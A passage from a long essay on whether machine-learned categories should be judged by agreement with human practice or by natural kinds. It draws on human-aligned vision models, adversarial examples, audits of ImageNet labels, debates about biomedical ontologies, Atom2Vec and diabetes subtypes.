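| Broad category | 36–57 | 66–69 | 62 |
| Details within one category | 46–63 | 59–63 | 66 |
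| Class membership (two from one class, one from another) | 70–94 | up to 93 | 89 |

On broad categories, the trained models agreed with the majority more often than people agreed with one another. The models also became less certain about the sets that people took longer to answer. But people agreed on broad categories only 62 per cent of the time, so even a system that matches the majority will differ from the judgements of a large minority. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that human representations may also vary between cultures.

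Fit with people also improved performance on most of the new tasks. In one test, the models had to classify pictures after seeing a single labelled example of each class. Scores rose in 32 of 40 comparisons, and one model's score on pictures of pets rose to 2.7 times its previous level. In another test, the models learned a class from some of its subgroups and then had to recognise others, as if someone had learned "dog" from terriers and spaniels and then met a poodle. All the models improved on this test. They also improved by up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of natural photographs that networks often misclassify.

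The subgroup test comes close to measuring whether a category is projectible, since the models had to apply it to cases unlike those they had seen. Goodman would expect categories that people have long used for prediction to do well here. A realist can also explain the result. People group lizards with other animals because they know that lizards move, eat and breed, which a photograph of a lizard on a leaf doesn't show. Their judgements therefore gave the models information about the world that the pictures lacked.

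The results don't show which explanation is right, because people also wrote the test labels. Some labels, such as bird species, have a basis in biology, while others, such as scene types, depend more on human interests. A better test of the realist's view would have the models predict something that nobody judged by eye, such as an animal's body temperature.

An earlier method matched human judgements slightly better than a rival did but performed worse on other tasks. Muttenthaler and colleagues limited this problem by penalising adjustments that disturbed what their teacher model had learned about close similarities. They add that human judgements contain flaws and contradictions, so a perfect match may not be desirable.

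The training also made the models more alike. Those that had learned by different methods arranged pictures quite differently before it, but much more similarly afterwards. The cause is known here because the team trained them all on judgements derived from the same human answers. Human practice can therefore make networks converge, although this doesn't show that it caused the convergence found in other experiments.

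### Photographs with the wrong labels

People's judgements helped these models, but networks also succeed with features that people don't use. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) considers a network that tells sweaters from shoes. It could rely on the overall shape, which defines the two classes, or on shoelaces, which people also use as a clue. It could also use a fine texture that is typical of sweaters but that people ignore, or something found only in the training pictures, such as their backgrounds.

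For some years, adversarial examples suggested that networks often rely on accidents of this last sort. In the best-known case, researchers changed a photograph of a panda so slightly that people couldn't see the difference, and a network labelled it a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. Many researchers thought the network had learned noise, chance patterns in its training set that would be useless elsewhere.

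In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues tested this explanation. They altered ordinary photographs imperceptibly so that a network assigned each one to a different class, then relabelled each photograph with that class. A picture that anyone would call a dog might now have the label "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their normal labels. The new network did far better than guessing. If the alterations had been noise, it would have learned nothing useful about cats.

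The researchers also removed from a training set the features that people can't recognise. Networks trained on what remained were harder to fool but less accurate on normal photographs. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* reports that several other research groups, including some that had doubted the findings, later replicated and extended them.

The experiment resembles Goodman's riddle. In ordinary photographs, the features that people recognise as a cat's and the hidden features occur together, so a normal training set supports two rules equally well. The altered pictures separate the two kinds of feature, as the arrival of *t* would separate green from grue. Unlike grue, the hidden features have worked when tested on new cases.

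Later work has made the contrast between people and networks less sharp. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some concepts that people have and some that people lack, and he speculates that more of the useful concepts are ones people lack. He also thinks networks often fail to give more weight to the more important features. For example, a panda's shape should settle its category even if its fur has a texture typical of gibbons. *MAME*, a study of images that differ physically but look the same to people, cites evidence that altering an image to target a network's later processing can also change the category people see. Its own experiments suggest that people and networks still differ in the earlier stages of vision.

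People may also be able to detect more of these features than they normally use. In a 2019 experiment, Zhou and Firestone showed people images that had fooled networks. Many of the images looked meaningless, but people did better than chance at guessing which label a computer would choose.

### Noise, hidden structure or artefact

The result of Ilyas and colleagues rules out noise as the whole explanation. The hidden features may be real properties of cats and dogs. Buckner argues that they could instead be artefacts, which help with prediction but arise from an interaction between the data and the method used to process it.

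A lens flare in a photograph is a good guide to the position and brightness of a lamp, but its shape and colour depend as much on the lens as on the lamp. Buckner gives another example from when he lived in Germany. Sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest gave him visual migraines while he cycled, and he had them nowhere else in the country. The jagged patterns he saw perfectly predicted that he was in that forest, but they were not a feature of it.

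Features that people can't perceive can also be real. Many birds have an extra type of colour-detecting cell, so plumage that looks dull to people may have strong contrasts for another bird. Buckner suggests that something similar may be true of proteins, long molecules that fold into complicated shapes. In 2018 the program AlphaFold beat the best existing models on 40 of 43 test proteins. Later research suggested that such programs may use patterns that are spread across the whole molecule and are hard for people to grasp. If those patterns are real, biologists who look only for familiar features will miss them.

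Buckner proposes three ways to tell hidden structure from artefacts:

- **Find the cause.** Early programs for generating images often produced faint checkerboard patterns. Engineers traced these to the size of the steps in which the programs processed an image, and were then able to reduce them.
- **Compare different methods.** A feature that turns up in networks with very different designs is less likely to come from any one design. The difficulty is knowing which parts of the design to vary.
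- **Intervene.** Medicine that stopped Buckner's migraines would not have changed the forest. If biologists could alter one of the patterns in a protein and get the fold they predicted, that would be strong evidence that the pattern is real.

Suppose a network identifies jadeite from a faint pattern that no jeweller can see. If the pattern is noise, the network will fail on photographs of new stones. If the pattern comes from the way one camera's software handles polished surfaces, the network may work for years, until the photographs are taken with a different camera. If the pattern comes from the crystal structure, it should appear in photographs from any camera that is sharp enough, and networks of other designs should detect it too.

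In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) made a comparison of the second kind, using hundreds of thousands of dimensions, or directions of variation, in the representations of networks with different designs, tasks and training data. The dimensions that recurred across networks also best matched activity in human brains, and fewer than ten per network accounted for most of the match. This suggests that dimensions shared by many networks are often shared by people too. It doesn't show that the rest are artefacts, since one network may detect something real that the others miss.

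The two standards lead to different judgements of hidden features. If the standard is human practice, a feature that nobody uses does not count. The altered dog is then a dog because people class it as one, and the network is wrong to call it a cat even if the hidden feature is real. Goodman allowed for new categories, so the feature could become entrenched if scientists started making predictions with it. But an artefact could become entrenched in the same way, and nobody could tell it from a real feature by the record of use.

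A realist would accept a hidden feature at once if a mechanism connects it with the other properties of cats, even if no one had ever noticed it. For the same reason, she would not count an artefact as part of the kind, however long it had predicted well. She would agree that the altered picture shows a dog, but her reason would be that altering the photograph did not change the animal's ancestry or anatomy.

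Buckner acknowledges that purposes complicate this. The director J. J. Abrams deliberately filled a *Star Trek* film with lens flares, so in that film they are part of the picture. Buckner also thinks the intervention test may be too strict for some sciences, which have to rely on patterns that hold across many situations.

### What agreement with people can show

Agreement with people is good evidence that a network will sort ordinary cases as its users expect, if those cases resemble the ones in the test. For a program that sorts pictures of clothes in an online shop, that may be enough. But matching people's answers does not show that the network reached them the same way people did. In the experiment with relabelled photographs, the new network often gave the normal answers after learning from features that people can't see.

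Comparing representations helps only a little. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* describes networks of several designs that matched human judgements well, but at different depths. One common design always matched best in its final layer, while another, trained on images paired with text, matched best in its middle layers.

Freiesleben therefore sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must respond to instances of the concept, and removing or changing it must affect how the network uses that concept. He finds that researchers often check only the first. In one image network, they linked as many as 37 units to "aeroplane". When researchers removed units of this sort in a follow-up study, performance on the related class fell by only about 8 per cent on average, though by half in one extreme case.

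Agreement with people also cannot show that a network's categories are natural kinds, because the network may copy people's mistakes. A model trained on the judgements of people who thought whales were fish could match them perfectly and be wrong about how whales breathe. Disagreement is no easier to interpret. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) warn in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that researchers tend to take human perception as their reference point and can misread results because of it. The image classifier that put lizards near fruit disagreed with people and was wrong, while Llama-3.1-70B included real orchids that were missing from people's lists. Telling these cases apart required knowledge of lizards and orchids.

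## Audits of category systems written by people

Computer vision researchers face the same difficulty when they score their models. For more than a decade they have reported how often a model's answer matches the label in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into classes. An answer that differs from the label counts as an error even when the label is wrong. Several teams have therefore checked the labels against the photographs, and they have had to decide for each class what would make a label right.

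### Where the thousand classes came from

ImageNet's creators took their classes from WordNet, a database of English that groups words with the same meaning into sets called synsets. Each synset has a short definition and a place in a hierarchy, where "greyhound" falls under "dog" and "dog" falls under "mammal". *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that ImageNet had photographs for 21,841 synsets by then.

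Most research on ImageNet uses only 1,000 of its classes, which the organisers of an annual competition selected. In 2010 they drew synsets at random and dropped the obscure ones. In 2011 they changed 321 classes, partly to remove those that are hard to draw a box around, such as "New Zealand beach". In 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test whether programs could make fine distinctions, and the list has stayed the same since. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook on machine learning, counts 118 dog breeds and remarks that the reason for the exact choice of classes is not entirely clear. The organisers made sure that no class was an ancestor of another in WordNet's hierarchy, and they took this to mean that no two classes overlapped.

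They searched for photographs by entering each synset's words into several search engines, in English and in translation. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check the results. Each worker saw a batch of photographs with one WordNet definition and a link to Wikipedia, and selected the ones that showed the thing defined. Several workers voted on each photograph, and a class such as "Burmese cat" needed more agreement than "cat". The workers did not choose among the 1,000 classes, so someone who saw a horned desert snake under the heading "horned viper" had no reason to wonder whether another class fitted it better.

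Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the competition's test photographs themselves and found five wrong labels, which put the accuracy at 99.7 per cent.

### Seven annotators and 50,000 photographs

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (August 2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues published new labels for the 50,000 validation photographs, which researchers generally use to score models. They judged about 12 per cent of the original labels wrong. At that rate, a sample of 1,500 should contain about 180 errors, not the five found in the earlier check. That check used test photographs, but this probably doesn't explain the gap, because the organisers had collected the test and validation photographs together and divided them at random. More likely, the earlier checkers, like the paid workers, only asked whether each photograph looked like an example of its label.

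The new team trained seven annotators, none of whom specialized in telling similar species apart. The annotators worked on groups of related classes, so that easily confused ones came up together. Before labelling anything, they studied the photographs in each class and wrote a working definition for it. The table gives the results.

| What the photograph shows | Original label | Photographs | Share |
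|---|---|---|---|
| Objects from one class | right | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| Objects from several classes | right | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| Objects from one class | wrong | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Objects from several classes | wrong | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| Nothing from any of the 1,000 classes | wrong | 1,886 | 3.8% |

Of the photographs, 33.3 per cent have several valid labels. One labelled "computer mouse" in ImageNet also shows a keyboard, a mobile phone, a desk and a T-shirt. In such cases, the original label usually depended on which search engine terms had brought up the photograph.

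Volkov and colleagues had expected to settle the rules in advance but had to keep revising them during the work. At first the annotators labelled every object they could find, including a tiny sock in a photograph of a fountain. The labels then depended on how hard each annotator looked, so the team limited them to objects that people notice at once. The team also decided that a toy gun should be labelled as a gun, with a tag to show that it is a representation. When a class's photographs didn't match its name, the team preferred to keep the photographs and change the name. For example, WordNet defines one class as the spike of a cereal plant, but most of the photographs in that class show maize.

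Goodman thought that people correct rules and inferences by comparing them with each other, and these annotators did much the same with definitions and photographs. But the photographs were whatever search engines had returned years earlier, so the annotators were adjusting definitions to fit a collection that represented neither the settled practice of any community nor a division in nature.

Other people who relabel the same photographs get different results. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares the new labels with a relabelling from 2020. Among photographs the annotators were sure about, the new annotators judged 11.1 per cent of the original labels wrong, and the earlier ones judged 15.7 per cent wrong. The two groups agree on whether the original label is right for 86 per cent of photographs, which implies that both judged only about 6 per cent of the labels wrong. The figure of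 12 per cent is therefore better read as one careful team's judgement than as a measurement.

The wrong labels also affect what models learn. Volkov and colleagues tested EVA-02, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, and GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. On photographs with objects from one class, EVA-02 gave the corrected label 91.5 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 only 77.9 per cent. Where the original label had been wrong, though, EVA-02 scored 35.6 per cent and GPT-5.4 scored 46.1. EVA-02 had probably learned some of the labellers' mistakes along with their categories. (In a later round of checking, the annotators saw suggestions from other language models that can process images, which may have favoured GPT-5.4 a little.)

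### Laptops and notebooks

Some disputes about labels are about what words mean. ImageNet has one class for "laptop", which WordNet defines as a portable computer small enough to use in your lap, and another for "notebook", "a small compact portable computer". In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) ran OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures with words, on the training photographs from these and other doubtful classes and recorded its predictions.

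| ImageNet's label | OpenCLIP's answers |
|---|---|
| laptop | notebook 44.6%, laptop 35.8%, other 19.6% |
| notebook | notebook 65.8%, laptop 17.2%, other 17.0% |
| tabby | tabby 76.4%, tiger cat 8.5%, other 15.1% |
| tiger cat | tabby 57.2%, tiger 23.8%, tiger cat 6.9%, other 12.1% |
| tiger | tiger 99.2%, tabby 0.1%, other 0.7% |

OpenCLIP classified laptops as "notebooks" more often than as "laptops". Its answers alone can't show whether the model or the labels were wrong. Kisel and colleagues blame the labels, because people once used "notebook" for slimmer, less powerful machines but now use the two words interchangeably. Their evidence for this is a little weak because it comes from language models' answers. Shop listings from different years would have been more direct evidence.

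If usage has changed in this way, examining the computers would not restore the distinction. Kisel and colleagues suggested either merging the two classes or no longer penalising models that confuse them. The 2026 team chose the milder option, keeping both classes and accepting either answer. An engineer who judges by natural kinds could agree, because classes that no longer differ in size or power don't help predict either one. But only fit with practice explains why the right answer for the same photographs changed.

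### A snake from the wrong continent

How people use words matters much less to the correct label for a photograph labelled "horned viper" in ImageNet. The horned viper lives in the Sahara, and the sidewinder, a rattlesnake, lives in the deserts of North America. They evolved separately to look so similar that most people can't tell them apart. Volkov and colleagues relabelled the snake as a sidewinder after a search for copies of the photograph led them to a wildlife biologist based in Utah.

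More votes from Mechanical Turk would not have helped, because the voters would have made the same mistake. Most would surely have withdrawn the label if someone had told them where the snake lived and what it was related to, so they were not using "horned viper" in a looser sense that includes American snakes. The species also matters for predictions that nobody can make from the photograph, such as which antivenom will work. A realist would say that these hidden properties occur together because of common ancestry, as they do in Boyd's property clusters.

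In an earlier audit, *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) recruited 20 experts to check all 269 of ImageNet's classes of wild animals. The experts judged 12.3 per cent of the 13,450 validation photographs to be in the wrong class, including 7 per cent of the birds, 27 per cent of the reptiles and 60 per cent of the photographs labelled as horned vipers. Some other classes had error rates at least as high as the horned vipers'.

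| Class | Photographs with the wrong label | What many of them show |
|---|---|---|
| Black-footed ferret | 98% | domestic ferrets |
| Kit fox | 92% | young foxes of other species |
| Goldfinch | 90% | American goldfinches |
| Centipede | 60% | millipedes and caterpillars |
| Leaf beetle | 52% | other beetles sitting on leaves |

Some of these errors, such as calling a millipede a centipede, are mistakes by any standard. But an American who calls the yellow bird in her garden a goldfinch is using the word as her neighbours do. Her label is wrong only because ImageNet's class also gives a Latin name, *Carduelis carduelis*, which belongs to a bird of Europe, Asia and Africa. "Kit" is similarly an ordinary word for any young fox. If everyday English had set the standard, the experts would have accepted many of these photographs and the error rate would have been lower.

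A class can also cause problems when all its labels are correct. All the validation photographs of jays do show jays, but 62 per cent show the blue jay of North America, one of 49 species. A model that learns "jay" from them may fail on the green jay, which looks very different. The choice of classes is also lopsided, with 93 for mammals and 27 for insects, although biologists know of about six thousand species of mammals and a million of insects. Any realist would say that most of these animals belong to real groups, but people's interests decided which groups were included.

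### When usage is divided

The class "tiger cat" has both kinds of problem. WordNet defines its synset as a cat with a striped coat, meaning a domestic cat. Another synset with the same name, for a striped wild cat of Central and South America, is not among the 1,000 classes. Searches for "tiger cat" return both kinds of cat as well as tigers, and ImageNet's class contains all three. Kisel and colleagues infer from OpenCLIP's output that nearly a quarter of the training photographs show tigers.

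The tigers in ImageNet's "tiger cat" class are clearly errors, since ImageNet has a separate class for tigers. The domestic cats and wild cats are harder to judge, because people use "tiger cat" for both. Kisel and colleagues think the wild cats are the more common meaning, but no fact about cats determines which meaning the class should have. Once someone has chosen a meaning, a zoologist can separate the domestic cats from the wild ones. Even then, the domestic meaning overlaps with the "tabby" class, because most dictionaries treat tiger cats as a type of tabby.

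In Britain, "weasel" usually means a few small species, while Americans may use it for the whole family, which includes minks, polecats and ferrets. A photograph of a mink in the "weasel" class is therefore an error in British usage but may be correct in American usage. An expert who checked four classes from this family for Kisel and colleagues accepted 44 per cent of the photographs labelled as weasels, 68 per cent of the minks, 32 per cent of the polecats and 2 per cent of the black-footed ferrets.

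Biology doesn't always offer a single boundary either. One of Luccioni and Rolnick's experts explained that "cricket" can mean one family of insects or a much larger suborder. The suborder includes katydids, which the British call bush-crickets. Both groups are real branches of the insect family tree, so a realist could accept either. Someone still has to choose which branch the label refers to, and can only base that choice on usage or the purpose of the software.

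ImageNet's animal classes went wrong because the workers couldn't identify the species and because the definitions often didn't specify which group the workers were supposed to identify.

Some photographs also have more than one correct label. A "tusker" is an elephant with long tusks, and most tuskers are African elephants, which have their own class. A photograph of an African elephant with long tusks therefore belongs in both classes, much as Dupré would expect of classifications that cut across each other. The organisers' check missed this overlap because neither class is an ancestor of the other in WordNet. Allowing several labels for each photograph, as the 2026 team did, removes the need to choose between them.

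### Classes of people

The full ImageNet once had 2,832 classes of people. In September 2019 the artist Trevor Paglen and the researcher Kate Crawford drew wide attention to them with ImageNet Roulette, a website that gave people's photographs labels from the collection. Some of the labels were insulting, and Paglen and Crawford said that these came entirely from ImageNet's own categories, according to Euronews' *Everyday people* (2019). ImageNet's maintainers were already studying the problem and had stopped offering the full collection for download in January 2019.

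Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, trace the problem to WordNet's "stagnant concept vocabulary". WordNet's compilers had recorded the words people used, including slurs, and ImageNet's creators looked for pictures to go with them. In 2009 ImageNet's creators removed synsets that WordNet marked as offensive, but they missed many other offensive ones. Twelve graduate students went through the list again and flagged 1,593 classes as offensive or sensitive. The team judged that people could recognise only 158 of the remaining 1,239 by sight. In March 2021 ImageNet (2021) announced the removal of 2,702 classes of people. The 1,000 competition classes stayed the same, since only three are kinds of person: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

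"Philanthropist" is one of the team's examples of a class that can't be recognised by sight. People use the word to make predictions, and some people really do give away large sums. A class could therefore meet both standards and still be useless to a program that works only from a photograph.

The offensive classes are a harder case for Goodman. Many slurs have a long history of use, and bigots make predictions with them, so entrenchment is no reason to keep such a class. A realist can reply that those predictions are mostly false, but that reply doesn't cover the labels for religion and sexual orientation, which the students also marked as unsafe. Such a label may be true of someone and still cause harm when a program guesses it from her face, so the objection to it is moral. Yang and colleagues expect the list to need more revision because ideas of what is offensive keep changing.

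Removing a category from the official list didn't stop researchers from using it. Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, examined 65 published image models. Twenty of these were published after the cleaned version was released, but only one had used it. Twenty-four had used the 2011 version, which was no longer on ImageNet's website. Luccioni and Crawford also think that cleaning the list leaves a deeper problem, which they call "automated essentialism", the sorting of human identity into a fixed set of classes by appearance alone.

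### Concepts or things

WordNet's compilers set out to record what English words mean, so they could include words for things that don't exist. People who write ontologies for medicine and biology have argued for decades about whether they should likewise record what specialists' terms mean, including terms for things that don't exist.

In *A Translation Approach to Portable Ontology Specifications* (1993), the computer scientist Tom Gruber gave a much-quoted definition of an ontology as "an explicit specification of a conceptualization". A conceptualization, in his sense, is a simplified view of some part of the world that people adopt for a purpose. Gruber wanted programs built by different teams to exchange information, which requires the teams to use their terms in the same way. Two hospitals that agree on what "pneumonia" covers can share records even if pneumonia turns out to be several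 diseases. His definition is close to the standard of fit with practice, except that a new conceptualization has no history of use.

The philosopher Barry Smith objected that this is too permissive. He argued in *Beyond Concepts* (2004) that the terms of a scientific ontology should stand for types of thing that exist, such as types of cell or disease, and not for concepts in people's minds. His concern applies to an old American list of medical codes, which had separate codes for tuberculosis depending on the laboratory work, including one for cases where the laboratory had not yet examined a sample. Once the laboratory tested the sample, the patient moved to another class, although her disease had not changed. Bodenreider, Smith and Burgun criticised terms of this sort in *The Ontology-Epistemology Divide* (2004) because they mix up a disease with what doctors know about it.

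Smith and his colleagues also developed Basic Formal Ontology, a short list of very general classes for specialists to build on. Its main division is between things that last through time, such as a heart, and processes, such as a heartbeat, and nothing can be both. If one editor files "inflammation" under processes and another files it under swollen tissue, a program that combines their work can detect the contradiction. The editors then have to decide which they meant, or use two terms.

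### Merrill's objection and the reply

Gary Merrill, a philosopher who had worked on medical vocabularies in the drug industry, attacked this approach in *Ontological Realism: Methodology or Misdirection?* (2010). He agreed with many of the complaints that Smith and the physician Werner Ceusters had made about older vocabularies, but he denied that realism was needed to fix the problems.

Merrill distinguished two beliefs that are often called realism. One is that cells and diseases exist whatever anyone thinks of them, which most biologists accept. The other is that, besides individual cells, there is a universal, a single thing that all cells have in common. Philosophers have argued about universals since Plato. An editor who has never heard of them, or who rejects them, can still write clear definitions and distinguish a disease from the tests for it. An editor who is unsure about a term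 also can't settle the matter by looking for its universal, because universals can't be observed.

Smith and Ceusters replied the same year in *Ontological Realism: A Methodology for Coordinated Evolution of Scientific Ontologies*. They said that Merrill had found no errors in their ontologies and had criticised views about universals that they didn't hold. They presented realism as a working method, in which editors should include a term when scientists have good evidence that things of that type exist, and revise it when the evidence changes. They also argued that this helps separate groups keep their ontologies consistent with each other, because they are all trying to describe the same world.

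Merrill seems right about universals. The snake from Utah is a sidewinder whether or not sidewinders share a universal, and the 2026 team didn't need a view on that to correct the label. But his objection is weaker against the working method. When two groups' descriptions of cells conflict, at least one group has made a mistake that further research might expose. If each group were describing only its own concepts, both descriptions may be accurate, and neither group would have a reason to change.

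### An absent thumb

The two approaches differ over how to record that a baby was born without a left thumb. An editor who follows Gruber can add the term "absent thumb", since doctors use it and know what it means. Anyone who searches for it will find the right patients. But someone might file it under "thumb", as a careless editor might file "broken thumb", and a program would then infer that the baby has a thumb.

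A strict realist won't accept "absent thumb" as a type of thing, because there are no absent thumbs in the world, only hands without thumbs. Ceusters, Elkin and Smith therefore proposed a relation called "lacks" in 2007, which lets a record state that a particular hand lacks any part of the type "thumb". A program can draw the correct conclusions from that statement without reasoning about an imaginary thumb.

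In practice, the approaches can lead to the same arrangement. The Human Phenotype Ontology, which doctors use to describe the signs of genetic disorders, includes the term "Absent thumb" but files it under abnormalities, not under thumbs. Doctors keep the phrase they know, and programs don't conclude that an absent thumb is a kind of thumb. An editor could choose this arrangement by following Smith's principle or by noticing that filing the term under thumbs gave wrong answers.

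### Whether realism makes better ontologies

There is little direct evidence either way. Lord and Stevens, in *Adding a Little Reality to Building Ontologies for Biology* (2010), worked through several examples of how to describe the results of biological experiments and concluded that realist rules suit some subjects but make others needlessly complicated. Their examples show this added complication, but they chose the examples themselves.

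In *The Use of Foundational Ontologies in Ontology Development* (2011), Maria Keet compared small ontologies that participants built after a lecture on the subject. About a third chose to start from a foundational ontology, a ready-made set of general classes. On average, they added more classes and more logical statements about them than those who started from scratch. But participants chose their own method, so the keener ones may have made the more demanding choice. One of the foundational ontologies on offer was DOLCE, whose designers wanted to capture the categories behind ordinary language and common sense. A benefit from starting with general classes is therefore not evidence for realism in particular.

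A better experiment would randomly assign teams to build an ontology of the same diseases on one principle or the other. Researchers could then compare how well programs using each ontology find patients or suggest diagnoses for cases that neither team had seen. Hoehndorf, Dumontier and Gkoutos argued in 2013 that ontologies should be judged by their success in scientific applications like these, but comparing the two principles this way does not seem to have become standard.

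Several hundred ontology projects use Basic Formal Ontology, many of them in biology and medicine. It became an international standard, ISO/IEC 21838-2, in 2021, and in 2024 the US Department of Defense and intelligence agencies adopted it as a baseline for their own ontologies. The same series of standards has included DOLCE since 2023, so the standards body has not chosen between describing the world and describing how people think about it. Smith and Ceusters cited the uptake of their method in its defence. But wide use shows that Basic Formal Ontology is becoming entrenched, and by their own principle, entrenchment can't show that its categories are the right ones.

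## Cases from chemistry, medicine and the study of emotion

In some sciences, researchers can test a machine's categories against better evidence than wide use or expert labels. They can compare the categories with something nobody used to form them, such as the electrons in an atom, which patients later develop kidney disease, or what a person says she is feeling. They can also repeat the analysis on new data to see whether the same categories appear again. Machine categories have done fairly well on these tests in chemistry, and less well in medicine and the study of emotion.

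### The periodic table from a list of formulas

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Atom2Vec*, wanted a program to learn about the chemical elements from the formulas of compounds alone. They took the formulas from the Materials Project, a large public database. Bismuth selenide, Bi₂Se₃, has two atoms of bismuth for every three of selenium. From this formula, the program records what the team calls an environment for each element: bismuth can occur as two atoms alongside three of selenium, and selenium as three atoms alongside two of bismuth. The program's full table had 85 rows, one for each type of atom, and 54,032 columns, one for each environment.

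Elements with similar rows probably behave alike, but most of the table is empty, and two similar elements may have no environment in common. In a small example from Zhou and colleagues, sulphur occurs only with bismuth and oxygen only with antimony. Other elements occur in both environments, which suggests that the environments are alike, and therefore that sulphur and oxygen are too. The team used a standard mathematical method to detect such indirect similarities and reduce each row to 20 numbers.

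They then clustered 34 elements from the main columns of the periodic table, which chemists call groups. The clusters matched these groups only partly, although they reported an exact match. The alkali metals (such as sodium), the alkaline earth metals (such as calcium), oxygen's group and chlorine's group separated, but Groups III, IV and V merged into one large cluster. Thallium, from Group III, was placed close to the alkali metals, and lead, from Group IV, close to the alkaline earths.

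A realist about categories doesn't have to count those last two as mistakes. Thallium usually loses one electron when it forms a compound, as sodium does, and lead often loses two, as calcium does. The data contained nothing about electrons, but elements in the same column have the same number of outer electrons, which largely determines the proportions in which they combine. A program can therefore find evidence of the columns in the formulas.

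But people had a large part in deciding what was on the list. Zhou and colleagues left out rare elements and compounds of more than four elements, and they kept duplicate entries, so some formulas counted more than once. More importantly, chemists had chosen which compounds to try to make. They often start with a known compound and replace one element with another from the same column of the periodic table. If someone makes rubidium chloride because potassium chloride exists, the list partly reflects the table that the program recovers from it. The chemists didn't decide which of their attempts would succeed, but the list doesn't distinguish combinations that failed from ones nobody tried.

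Predicting a property that the formulas don't contain is a better test. The team trained a small neural network to predict formation energy, the change in energy when a compound forms from its elements, for 5,645 crystals of one type. The network made smaller errors with Atom2Vec's numbers than with each element's row and column in the periodic table. The comparison may have slightly favored Atom2Vec, because the team padded the row and column with random numbers to make the inputs equally long. The energies were also calculated rather than measured in a laboratory.

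Later methods use other evidence. *Distributed Representations of Atoms and Materials for Machine Learning* (2021) points out that Atom2Vec can't give an element more numbers than there are types of atom in its table. It also describes Mat2Vec, which Tshitoyan and colleagues built in 2019 by applying Word2Vec to millions of scientific abstracts. The 2021 paper's own method, SkipAtom, learns from which atoms are neighbours in crystals, information that Zhou and colleagues had left for later work.

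Mat2Vec depends even more on human practice, since it learns from what scientists write. Its makers tested it on thermoelectric materials, which turn heat into electricity. Materials it ranked highly were about eight times as likely as others to be studied as thermoelectrics within five years. So the program could predict what scientists would study next, which counts in its favour if the standard is fit with human practice. A realist would judge it by whether the materials turned out to work.

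Most of Atom2Vec's groups meet both standards, because chemists use them constantly and outer electrons explain why the groups predict so much. The case therefore doesn't help in choosing between the standards, but it shows that a program can recover a natural grouping from data that people selected, at least where the grouping affects nearly everything in the data.

### Five groups of patients with diabetes

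Doctors divide most cases of diabetes into two types. In type 1, the immune system attacks the cells that make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. Type 2 covers most of the rest, and its patients vary widely. Some are heavy and respond poorly to their own insulin, while others are lean and don't make enough of it.

Ahlqvist, Storm and colleagues (2018), in *Novel subgroups of adult-onset diabetes and their association with outcomes*, looked for finer groups among 8,980 newly diagnosed adults in southern Sweden. They used six measurements: antibodies typical of type 1 diabetes, age at diagnosis, body mass index (a measure of weight for height), long-term blood sugar, and estimates of insulin production and insulin resistance. They put everyone with the antibodies into one group and used k-means to divide the others into four.

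| Group | Share of patients | Typical features |
|---|---|---|
| Severe autoimmune | 6.4% | antibodies, early onset, little insulin |
| Severe insulin-deficient | 17.5% | no antibodies, but otherwise much like the first group |
| Severe insulin-resistant | 15.3% | high BMI, strong resistance to insulin |
| Mild obesity-related | 21.6% | high BMI, little resistance to insulin |
| Mild age-related | 39.1% | older at diagnosis, mild disease |

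The choice of measurements, like the choice of distance metric in any clustering, partly determined the result in advance. The team chose its measurements on the theory that people develop diabetes when they can't produce enough insulin to meet the demand created by obesity and insulin resistance.

The complications patients later developed provided an independent check on the groups, because they were not among the six measurements. The insulin-resistant group had a much higher risk of diabetic kidney disease than the two mild groups, although doctors had been giving all three similar treatment. The insulin-deficient group had the highest risk of damage to the retina. Ahlqvist and colleagues found similar groups in three other collections of patients from Sweden and Finland.

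### What a replication has to leave open

Other teams have since repeated the work in many countries. *Precision subclassification of type 2 diabetes*, a systematic review from 2023, counted 22 studies that found the four groups without antibodies, and 12 that replicated links between the groups and patients' later health. The studies didn't all test the same thing, so these counts may overstate the support.

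Mori, Herder and colleagues (2026), in *Type 2 diabetes subtypes for precision medicine*, explain the differences. Some researchers assign new patients to the nearest of the original Swedish groups. Others run the clustering again but tell the program to find four groups. Both procedures assume there are four, so only a study that leaves the number open can fail to find four groups. An earlier survey by Varghese and colleagues found that 18 of 43 replications left the number open. Seven of these 18 found the original four groups. The other 11 found different groups or missed some of the original ones, though four of the 18 lacked the estimates of insulin production and resistance.

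Even the less strict tests sometimes fail. *Comparison of clustering and phenotyping approaches for subclassification of type 2 diabetes* divided Indian patients into a preset number of four groups, three of which matched the Swedish ones. The mild age-related group was missing, and the fourth group instead consisted of patients who both resisted insulin and made too little of it. *Etiologies underlying subtypes of long-standing type 2 diabetes* reports all four Swedish groups among 348 Emirati patients, plus a fifth group of mostly lean people with early onset, who made up 30 per cent of the total. But 57 per cent of the patients fell where groups overlapped. A 2025 study, *Appraisal of Clinical Explanatory Variables in Subtyping of Type 2 Diabetes*, concludes that the two severe groups are reproducible and the mild ones less stable.

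A grouping can replicate even when it doesn't correspond to distinct kinds. Suppose a doctor's patients have scores spread evenly from 1 to 8 on some measurement, and she uses k-means to divide them into two groups. It will put 1 to 4 in one group and 5 to 8 in the other. A doctor in another city whose patients have the same spread of scores will get the same two groups, although the gap between 4 and 5 is no larger than any other. The replication shows that the patients in the two cities are alike, but not that they come in two kinds.

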